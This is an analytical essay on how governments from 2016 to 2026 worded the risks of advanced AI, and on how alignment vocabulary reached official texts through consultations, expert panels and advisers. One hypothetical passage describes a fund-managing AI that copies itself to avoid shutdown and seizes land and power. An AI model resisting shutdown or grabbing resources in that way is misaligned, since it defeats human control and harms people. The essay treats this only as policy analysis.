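Britain is the odd case because its policy was more serious than its prime minister's speech. Two years after Johnson mentioned terminators in New York, his ministers told Parliament that they took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. There is no sign that the speech prompted them. It suggested that British policy would focus on rules for surveillance and a summit in London the following year, to which Johnson had invited the delegates.

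## The words governments chose

In a 2019 UN speech, Boris Johnson referred to terminators, and in 2021 his ministers wrote of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Both terms describe a dangerous machine, but only the second gives a reason for the danger. A full warning would cover what the machine can do, why it would cause harm and how great the harm would be, but most official terms cover only one of these.

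| Term | Capability | Cause of harm | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Far beyond people at nearly everything | – | – |
| Singularity | Machines quickly leave people behind | – | – |
| Strong AI | Equal to people, sometimes also conscious | – | – |
| General AI | At least equal to people at all cognitive tasks | – | – |
| AI that surpasses "human intellectual capacity" | Beyond people, by an unstated margin | – | – |
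| Controllability | – | Without it, people cannot correct or stop the machine | – |
| Value alignment | – | Without it, the machine's goals differ from what people intend | – |
| Non-aligned general AI | At least equal to people | Its goals differ from what people intend | – |
| Catastrophic risk | – | – | Very large |
| Existential risk | – | – | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential |

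The gaps allow people who disagree to accept the same words, as optimists and pessimists could with the European Parliament's 2017 recital. An official who accepts that AI poses an "existential risk" has not said whether the danger is an AI that defies its makers or one that obeys a tyrant. The 2026 essay in the Chinese party journal *Qiushi* covered all three parts in one sentence, but none of the early government texts compared here did.

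The capability column is the fullest, perhaps because policymakers tend to define AI by comparing it with human performance. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, cites this finding by Krafft and colleagues, who also found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions. Early government texts fit the finding, as American, British, German and Russian texts all defined general or strong AI by comparison with people. Krafft and colleagues also suggested that the human comparison might steer policymakers towards future threats. The early texts give less support to that suggestion, because the German strategy of 2018 mentioned no threat from general or strong AI and the Russian strategy of 2019 made it a research goal.

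Such definitions can also go out of date. In 2019 the Russian government treated a machine that could solve various problems "like a person" as a distant scientific aim. In July 2026 Russia passed a law on "large fundamental" models, which it defines as models that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least 1 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training (Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026)). The law's description is much like the 2019 one, but it applies to products that companies now sell.

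*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a proxy that gradually stops matching their real concern. In the 1990s, for example, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade because ordinary computers kept exceeding it.

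### One danger in four vocabularies

Suppose a company builds a general AI and tells it to maximise the returns of an investment fund. The system copies itself onto other computers so that nobody can shut it down. It keeps buying land, power stations and factories until people can no longer feed themselves. The sentences in the middle column below adapt the wording of four official texts to this example and are not quotations.

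| Text | The danger in its vocabulary | What the wording commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Ultimately, there is a possibility that in the long term the fund's AI could surpass human intellectual capacity. | Nothing. The sentence would be true even if the AI were harmless. |
| Japan, 2017 | The company should pay attention to the controllability of the fund's AI. | Nothing further. The company is free to ignore the request. |
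| United Kingdom, 2021 | The government takes seriously the long-term risk of a non-aligned fund AI, and the unforeseeable changes that it would mean. | Assessing the risk, which is a job for the Office for AI. |
| United States, 2023 | Long-term risks remain, including the existential risk associated with the fund's AI, and need additional research. | Support for research, on questions that someone still has to choose. |

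The American version mentions the worst outcome, but only the Japanese one calls for the company to do anything before releasing the system. None of the four would oblige anyone to stop the company. That would take a sentence like "No company may release a general AI until a regulator has confirmed that people can shut it down." This sentence doesn't mention extinction, so frightening words are a poor sign of how strong a commitment is.

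### Words that soften a claim

The recital the European Parliament adopted in 2017 contains four hedges in one line: "ultimately", "possibility", "in the long-term" and "could". "Possibility" and "could" mean the same thing here. "Ultimately" may repeat "in the long-term", or it may mean "fundamentally", as it seems to in a later recital on the legal nature of robots. Deleting "ultimately there is a possibility that" would not change the claim. The extra words show reluctance, but a reader still cannot tell how distant the event is or how likely, since "could" covers both a 1% chance and a 90% chance.

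The National Science and Technology Council went a little further in the 2016 White House report, though it hedged twice. It wrote that prudence required some attention to the possibility that harmful super-intelligence "might someday become possible".

The council also called general AI "notional" and the longer-term risks "speculative". "Notional" means that the machine did not exist, which was true in 2016, while "speculative" is a judgement about the evidence. Engineers can calculate fairly well what would happen if a dam that exists only on paper were built and then burst, so calling general AI notional does not settle how much anyone can know about its dangers.

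References to science fiction show where readers may have met an idea, not whether it is true. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon a century before astronauts made one. The council accurately observed that stories had long featured runaway machines, then turned to a more positive view. The European Parliament removed a reference to human survival from its draft but kept a mention of Karel Čapek, in whose play *R.U.R.* robots exterminate almost everyone. Germany provides a later example. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the research ministry started, has a diagram of three levels of AI in which only superintelligence carries the note "wie in Science-Fiction" ("as in science fiction").

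Officials can mention a claim without defending it by attributing it to unnamed people. In the White House report, "some" predict an intelligence explosion while "many researchers" hold the more positive view. The report gives no count of either group, so readers cannot check its implication that the optimists are more numerous. In 2018, UN News likewise attributed the fear of superintelligence to "legislators and technologists". The European Economic and Social Committee at least named Stephen Hawking in 2017, so readers could look up what he had said and judge whether he was a good authority on AI.

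Some hedging was reasonable, since nobody knew in 2016 when general AI would arrive. A hedge is useful when readers can test it. The covering letter to the White House report called broad human-level AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, which gave readers a rough probability and a date to compare with events.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

British ministers contrasted the "long term risk" of general AI with dangers "here and now". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that such labels mix up four separate questions:

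- how advanced the AI is
- when its effects occur
- how certain they are
- how extreme they are

They gave the White House report as an example, because it implicitly treats "long-term" concerns and concerns about general AI as the same thing.

Pairing present AI with near-term harm and advanced AI with long-term harm makes the exceptions easy to overlook. A hiring program already in use might keep one group out of good jobs for generations. A far more capable system might arrive within five years and do its damage at once. An official who had classed all advanced AI as "long-term" in 2018 would have had little reason to prepare for that.

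The labels also make arguments confusing. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now. Most witnesses before British MPs in 2016 made much the same mistake as Etzioni.

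People who work on present harms also object to the label "near term". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that it is inaccurate for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can imply that anyone who prioritizes them is short-sighted. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) calls the division between the near-term and long-term camps a "fuzzy split". The labels are also unfair to people concerned about future harms, because they make those harms sound optional.

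A government could avoid most of this by answering the four questions separately. Instead of "long-term risk", ministers could have written that the danger came from AI much more capable than any in 2021, that its timing was unknown, that the evidence was disputed and that the harm might be extreme. This would have been longer, but the Office for AI would have known what to look for.

### Does "existential" clarify or distort?

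The best argument for the word "existential" is that it distinguishes disasters that allow no recovery from those that do. A ministry that uses one word for both may wrongly plan to correct its mistakes afterwards.

The word also describes the size of the harm, however powerful the machine is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without being general, human-level or superintelligent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing systems could affect existential risks from other sources. For example, a false alarm from quite simple software might help start a nuclear war. An official who starts from the size of the harm might notice this risk, which someone watching only for superintelligence would miss.

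Critics answer that the word "existential" distorts priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the complaint that such worries are "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The word is also so alarming that discussion can end before anyone explains how the harm would happen. For example, the American research plan of 2023 named an existential risk in place of the four specific research topics of 2016.

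Speakers also use "existential" for risks that are catastrophic but not existential. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a news story in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called AI an "existential risk" that could kill or harm "many, many people". The American intelligence forecast of 2021 used the word in a similarly loose way.

On balance, "existential" is useful in a document that defines it and says what would cause the harm. Without a definition, "catastrophic" is safer, because it covers both extinction and lesser disasters and does not require officials to guess whether survivors could recover. The European Union later chose an even broader term, "systemic risks". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the EU's AI Act in defining these as large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies, and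 sorts them into 13 categories. The categories include loss of control, but also environmental harm and structural discrimination, so a regulator could do a lot of work on systemic risk without addressing human survival.

### What changes in translation

The term "strong AI" caused confusion in French and German because it has two meanings. John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program really has a mind. Many later writers used it for AI as capable as a person. Searle's Chinese room argument opposes the first idea, but French legislators discussed it in a 2017 report about whether machines might overtake people. If they had written "general AI", the argument would have looked much less relevant.

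The German strategy of 2018 defined "strong AI" without mentioning consciousness but included machines that exceed people, so the term also covers superintelligence. Ten days before the cabinet adopted the strategy, the government told members of the Bundestag in a written reply that its focus on "weak" AI did not limit funding instruments (Bundesregierung, 2018). The choice of term therefore limited the strategy's discussion more than its funding.

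According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, "AGI" has increasingly replaced "strong AI" in German. Confusion remains because some definitions still require conscious experience. *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, used both "AGI" and "Allgemeine Künstliche Intelligenz" and noted that scientists had not agreed on a definition.

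The standard English version of the Russian president's 2019 decree uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence (strong artificial intelligence)". The Russian text has *universalny (silny)*, literally "universal (strong)". The translation is reasonable, but a search of the original for the Russian word for "general" would miss this phrase. Russian, like Chinese, has one word for both "safety" and "security". The English version uses "security" for the decree's principle of *bezopasnost*, although "safety" would suit part of it better.

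The Japanese term for controllability, *seigyo kanōsei* (制御可能性), is more precise than the English. *Seigyo* means technical control, as of a motor or a chemical plant, while a Japanese speaker would normally use *shihai* for ruling over people. The English word "control" covers both, so "Who controls AI?" might be about who can switch a system off or about who has a monopoly on the technology.

### Did officials move from superintelligence to alignment?

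Going by the dates alone, officials seem to have written first about how intelligent machines might become and later about what the machines would aim for. The US Congress wrote about AI that "exceeds human capacity" in 2003, the European Parliament about AI that surpasses people in 2017, and the House of Lords committee about superintelligence in 2018. British ministers wrote about non-aligned general AI in 2021.

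Important exceptions keep this from being a general trend. Japan's experts wrote about goals, reward functions and emergency stops in April 2016. That October, the American research plan had a heading on "value-alignment", and a White House report discussed "super-intelligent" machines. The plan's 2023 edition no longer had that heading and named existential risk instead. Russia's 2019 strategy used the term "strong" AI, and a British minister spoke of superintelligence again in 2025.

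The intended reader explains the American and Japanese wording better than the year of publication does. Officials wrote about alignment and control for scientists and engineers, who needed problems they could work on. The White House report also discussed superintelligence because it had to respond to a public that had heard Musk and Hawking. The British strategy does not fit this explanation, because ministers used a researchers' term in a document for Parliament and business.

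Britain is also the only country where the wording moved in the expected direction, but the earlier wording came from a House of Lords committee and the later wording from ministers. Before 2022, only the American and British governments clearly used alignment terms in adopted texts. China may have done so too, if "robot alienation" meant machines with the wrong goals.

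## How the language reached government drafts

The American and British governments took their alignment terms from a small research field that few officials knew. Neither government published its drafts, so the evidence of how the terms reached them is mostly indirect. The table lists five possible routes, from best to worst documented.

| Route | What the record can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
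| Signed authorship | Who wrote the words | Mady Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament, and the signed amendments to it |
| Consultation reply | That officials received the words | The American consultation of 2016 |
| Seat on an expert panel | That a person had a chance to propose them | Japan's panel of 2016 |
| Staff moving into government | That a drafter probably knew them already | Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the American task force |
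| Private advice | Usually nothing | Advisers in Downing Street |

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the degree of influence. A ten-minute meeting with a minister may change a text more than a hundred written replies, but nobody outside the meeting can check what was said. Even a signed text proves only where its wording originated. Beckstead and Ord signed their chapter in the 2014 British evidence volume, but the chief scientific adviser's own report left AI out.

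### The workshop of June 2016

The American consultation left the fullest public record. On 27 June 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, which invited comments on eleven topics. The third was "the safety and control issues for AI", so officials had chosen that phrase before any reply arrived.

They had also made safety and control the subject of one of four public workshops. Spice (2016) announced it for Carnegie Mellon University, the co-host, in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, and said 17 technical experts would take part. Carnegie Mellon University's *Public Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the example of a driverless vehicle passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The organisers added two points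 that do not depend on superintelligence: safety becomes harder to ensure when a system changes its behaviour by learning, and harder still when it interacts with other learning systems.

According to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), the event lasted two days. Speakers at the first day's technical workshop included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google. The White House co-sponsored only the second day, which was public. That day's 17 main speakers worked for universities, companies and federal agencies, and none came from the Future of Life Institute, MIRI or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They included Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, which was about to send the White House its sceptical reply.

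### What the replies asked for

Anyone could answer the request for information by 22 July, in up to 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House technology officials, announced the release of all 161 replies in September. The full collection, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes one reply that reads in full "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably meaning Asimov's. Another person asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and a truck driver warned that AI would take his job. X, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, sent nearly the same text twice, so there were fewer than 161 respondents.

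MIRI picked out 14 replies about AI safety or the long term. Five came from people at institutes that worked on extreme risks: two from MIRI, and one each from Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute and Huw Price at Cambridge. There may have been other replies from such people, but these five were only 3% of all replies.

Bostrom's institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics: value learning, reward hacking, interruptibility (the off-switch problem) and scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means getting a system to behave as intended even when people rarely have time to check its work.

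Andrew Critch of MIRI asked for a change in how scientists are trained because he thought machine-learning researchers lacked a "security mindset", the habit of searching creatively for ways a system might fail. He acknowledged that building something and seeing what happens is often faster in data science, but he did not want anyone to build a superintelligent machine that way.

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that, over the very long term, AI systems would have to understand their users' values and be aligned with them. He added that public money could help researchers start on this before serious problems occurred.

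The sceptics' replies overlap with these more than their tone suggests. The AAAI dismissed fears of superintelligence as false perceptions, but it also called research on safer AI urgent and proposed a new, funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, so that people could supervise them. On this point it was more willing to restrict machines than MIRI, which feared superintelligence but whose director, Nate Soares, recommended against broad regulation.

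The US Chamber of Commerce, which rejected fears of rogue AI, also supported basic research into safety and bias. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, mainly wanted someone to "demystify" AI for the public. It thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Only the Niskanen Center's reply was mostly about what officials should avoid saying.

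### Matching phrases with the plan

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) appeared less than three months after the deadline for replies. Its two-sentence passage on long-term safety has its own heading, and most of the phrases in it have counterparts in the consultation.

| Wording in the plan | Closest wording in the replies | Another possible source |
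|---|---|---|
| "Value learning" | Bostrom's institute used the same name | The research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter |
| "Value-alignment" | Critch wrote of "value alignment", the AAAI of "values aligned with" users and society | General use among safety researchers |
| "Self-monitoring architectures" | The AAAI asked for "continual self-monitoring" | A 2016 article on AI that obeys laws and values |
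| "Confinement strategies" | None in MIRI's selection | Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic risk |
| Values "provably resistant to self-modification" | Soares hoped for "very strong guarantees" about behaviour | The same survey |

The reply and the plan describe value learning in very similar terms. The institute asked how a system could "infer the preferences of human users", and in the plan the system infers their "values, goals, or intentions". The similarity may suggest that the drafters copied the reply, but it does not prove that they did.

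But the plan cites the research priorities, the 2016 article and the survey, so its drafters could have found the ideas there. The council listed five sources for the plan: federal agencies, public discussions, a request for data from agencies, the consultation, and open publications. It had ordered the plan on 15 June, 12 days before it asked the public for comments.

The differences are also evidence against copying. Of the institute's four topics, only value learning appears in the passage on long-term safety. The passage omits interruptibility, although the AAAI had also mentioned using AI to detect dangerous behaviour in other systems and "safely shut them down". If the drafters were working through the replies, they left out an idea that both the institute and the AAAI had raised.

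Another passage shows that vocabulary can mislead readers about a document's sources. The plan lists "goal misspecification" as a safety challenge, meaning that a program's goals may differ from those its programmer intended. The term sounds like Bostrom or MIRI, but the footnote to the list cites a Defense Department presentation from March 2015.

A version of the plan from before 22 July would be much better evidence. If it lacked the term "value learning" and a later version included it, the reply would be a strong candidate for the source. Without that earlier version, the consultation shows only that officials had access to the ideas that summer.

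### Matheny and the American drafters

The drafters may not have needed the replies. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence research agency IARPA, co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan. Matheny could have written both sentences from his own knowledge, because he had worked at Bostrom's institute before he joined the government and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

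His career is probably the best single explanation for the passage, but this is an inference, because the council did not record who wrote which part. The task force had 11 other members, and the council thanked 17 more people for helping to write, edit or review the text. Parker or someone else may have known the same literature, since the plan also quotes the 2015 research priorities in its chapter on ethics.

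Critics can say that Matheny brought one institute's concerns into government, while defenders can answer that governments hire specialists for their knowledge and that few people knew much about this subject in 2016. As far as the public record shows, his position didn't bring any funding to the subject of the passage, and even IARPA's 2018 AI security programmes were about attackers.

### Two names on Japan's panel

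In April 2016, Japan's communications ministry published the names of its panel's members and the dates and titles of their talks. Two of the 36 members stand out for their interest in general AI: Koichi Takahashi, a biologist and computer modeller at the research institute RIKEN, and Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University.

Takahashi brought general AI into the text as something to build. His contribution is unusually easy to trace because Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications credited his slides under several diagrams in its annex on AI. One diagram separates narrow from general AI. Another shows "whole brain architecture", a plan to build a machine-learning module for each part of the brain and then connect them. The slides' title includes the words "open AGI strategy", and Takahashi spoke to the panel's economics group in February about an open platform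 for AI. This may be where the panel got the opinion, in its final report, that Japan should press other countries to develop general AI openly.

Inoue is known for arguing that general AI could put most people out of work, and for proposing a basic income in response. He worried about jobs rather than control of AI. He belonged to the economics group but not to the one on law and risk, and the ministry listed no talk by him.

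So neither man is an obvious source for the principle of controllability, which cited specific pages of Bostrom's book, and neither are the talks. Talks to the group on law and risk covered criminal law, data rights, predictive algorithms and consumer protection. A guest from Chiba University drew lessons from administrative and environmental law, which may explain why the panel discussed the precautionary principle. Four ministry researchers served as the panel's secretariat, and one of them may have written the footnotes citing Bostrom.

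### Britain before the 2021 strategy

Legislators had heard the argument from Oxford and Cambridge researchers, who gave evidence to both Houses, and at the 2017 meeting that the parliamentary group for future generations helped hold. But the sentence on non-aligned general AI came from ministers, and neither the evidence nor the meeting shows who wrote it.

*A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of notes from 2019 published with new comments in 2022, gives an advocate's view of those years. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power.) The author, who later campaigned for future generations, wrote that the Lords had endorsed the Cambridge centre's evidence on cyber security, dual-use technology and a possible AI arms race, but had not recognised the risk from superintelligence.

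The author did not think the government should recognise the risk yet either, because academics had not reached a consensus on it. The author thought recognition should come "further down the line" and that researchers should try to build that consensus in the meantime. By 2022 the author doubted that governments needed to name existential risk at all, as long as their rules would still work if extreme dangers appeared. This advocate was therefore asking for less than ministers gave in 2021. Other advocates may have asked for more, but ministers did not simply sign a strategy that campaigners had written.

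The notes also identify an obstacle in the rules for the National Risk Register, which at the time covered emergencies with at least a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening in Britain within five years. Most experts expected general AI around the 2040s, so it could hardly qualify, however much damage it might do. Some official documents therefore left it out because of the time limit rather than anyone's opinion of AI.

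People who suspect private influence usually point to two other routes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, advised officials on extreme risks. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019, had blogged about the safety of general AI before he took the job. Both had an interest in the subject and some access to government, so it is reasonable to guess that either may have influenced the sentence. But Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, ten months before the strategy came out, and no published draft, minute or drafter's account seems to connect either of them with the sentence.

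### The case for keeping the language out

The people who wanted officials to avoid this language had several reasons, and some were good.

*Public Interest Comment* (Hagemann, 2016), the Niskanen Center's full reply, relied on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A casino can calculate its risk at roulette, but nobody could calculate the chance of a runaway AI. Hagemann therefore wanted officials to stop talking about it as a known risk and to intervene only when harm became realistic. This would prevent regulators from inventing a probability to justify any rule they wanted. But Japan's experts made nearly the same distinction that year and reached the opposite conclusion, that uncertain dangers call for several scenarios and some preparation. Hagemann's rule also works badly for a danger that happens soon after it becomes realistic.

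At a 2015 debate in Washington, Robert Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, shared a panel with Soares and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, Atkinson agreed that safety work should begin at once but warned that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding and stop progress that would do a great deal of good. The Chamber of Commerce described one such benefit to the White House, saying that medical errors caused more than 250,000 American deaths a year and that AI could greatly reduce such errors.

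The ACM's AI group argued that people who overestimate AI may cause harm by using it carelessly where it is not good enough. For example, hospital staff who have read about superhuman machines might stop checking a mediocre diagnostic program. Dramatic language creates this risk even if superintelligence is possible.

Engine, a group that represents start-ups, complained that the term "AI" covers everything from recommendation software to the sentient beings of science fiction. It did not want speculation about such beings to hold back the software. Engine added that many systems improve through use, so restricting them might delay better safety measures. That is plausible for a program that recommends films, where mistakes do little harm, but much less so for a machine that people cannot switch off.

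Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, wanted officials to look beyond "clichés of robot rebellions" at harm that was already happening. It described crime-prediction software that was twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future offenders, and noted that algorithms were already informing parole decisions. It also suggested approval procedures for AI research, modelled on those for experiments on people.

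Nearly all these arguments are about public alarm and premature regulation. They are good reasons for a president to choose words carefully, but they hardly justify removing two sentences from a research plan that mostly funding officials would read. That may be why the worried researchers' vocabulary stayed in the plan, while the main White House report, which more people would see, set the subject aside.

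### Did a small network shape policy?

Some evidence supports the charge that a few well-funded people who knew one another got their private worry into public documents. In its reply, the Future of Life Institute recommended its own research priorities, MIRI's agenda and Amodei's paper. According to the Japanese annex, OpenAI, Goodfellow's employer, had started with a billion dollars from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others. Matheny had worked for Bostrom's institute, which was working with Google DeepMind.

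A small group could also expect to have more effect on AI policy than on policy in most fields, because few experts advised governments on AI. Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October that computer scientists had less of a tradition of advising governments than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers. High salaries at AI companies kept experts out of public service, and many people in the industry distrusted regulation on principle. As a result, governments had "little capacity to make smart policy" on AI. Baum runs the catastrophic-risk think tank GCRI, so he was one of the few experts involved.

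The reply to the charge is that expertise should enter government this way. The White House asked everyone the same questions and published the answers with names attached. Anyone who disagreed with Bostrom could say so, and several large organisations did. The Chamber of Commerce represented the interests of more than three million businesses and the AAAI had over 3,000 members, so the sceptics were well represented. They also had connections. Hagemann's response quoted a report by Atkinson against "techno-panic", and Atkinson had already debated the subject with MIRI's director.

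The reply seems right about the consultation. The worried researchers argued openly, faced organised opposition and secured two sentences, which may not have been their doing. If having rich donors were a reason for officials to ignore them, it would have been a reason to ignore the Chamber too.

The reply does not cover appointments and private advice. Nobody can answer an argument they have not seen, and a drafter's former employer is relevant even if the drafter acted properly. Publishing drafts and the names of the people consulted would remedy this, and would protect honest advisers as well as the public. The European Parliament already publishes amendments and the names of those who proposed them, so anyone can find out who wanted to delete the reference to the survival of the species. The files on the British sentence of 2021 may not be public until about 2041, when government files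 of that age normally reach the National Archives.
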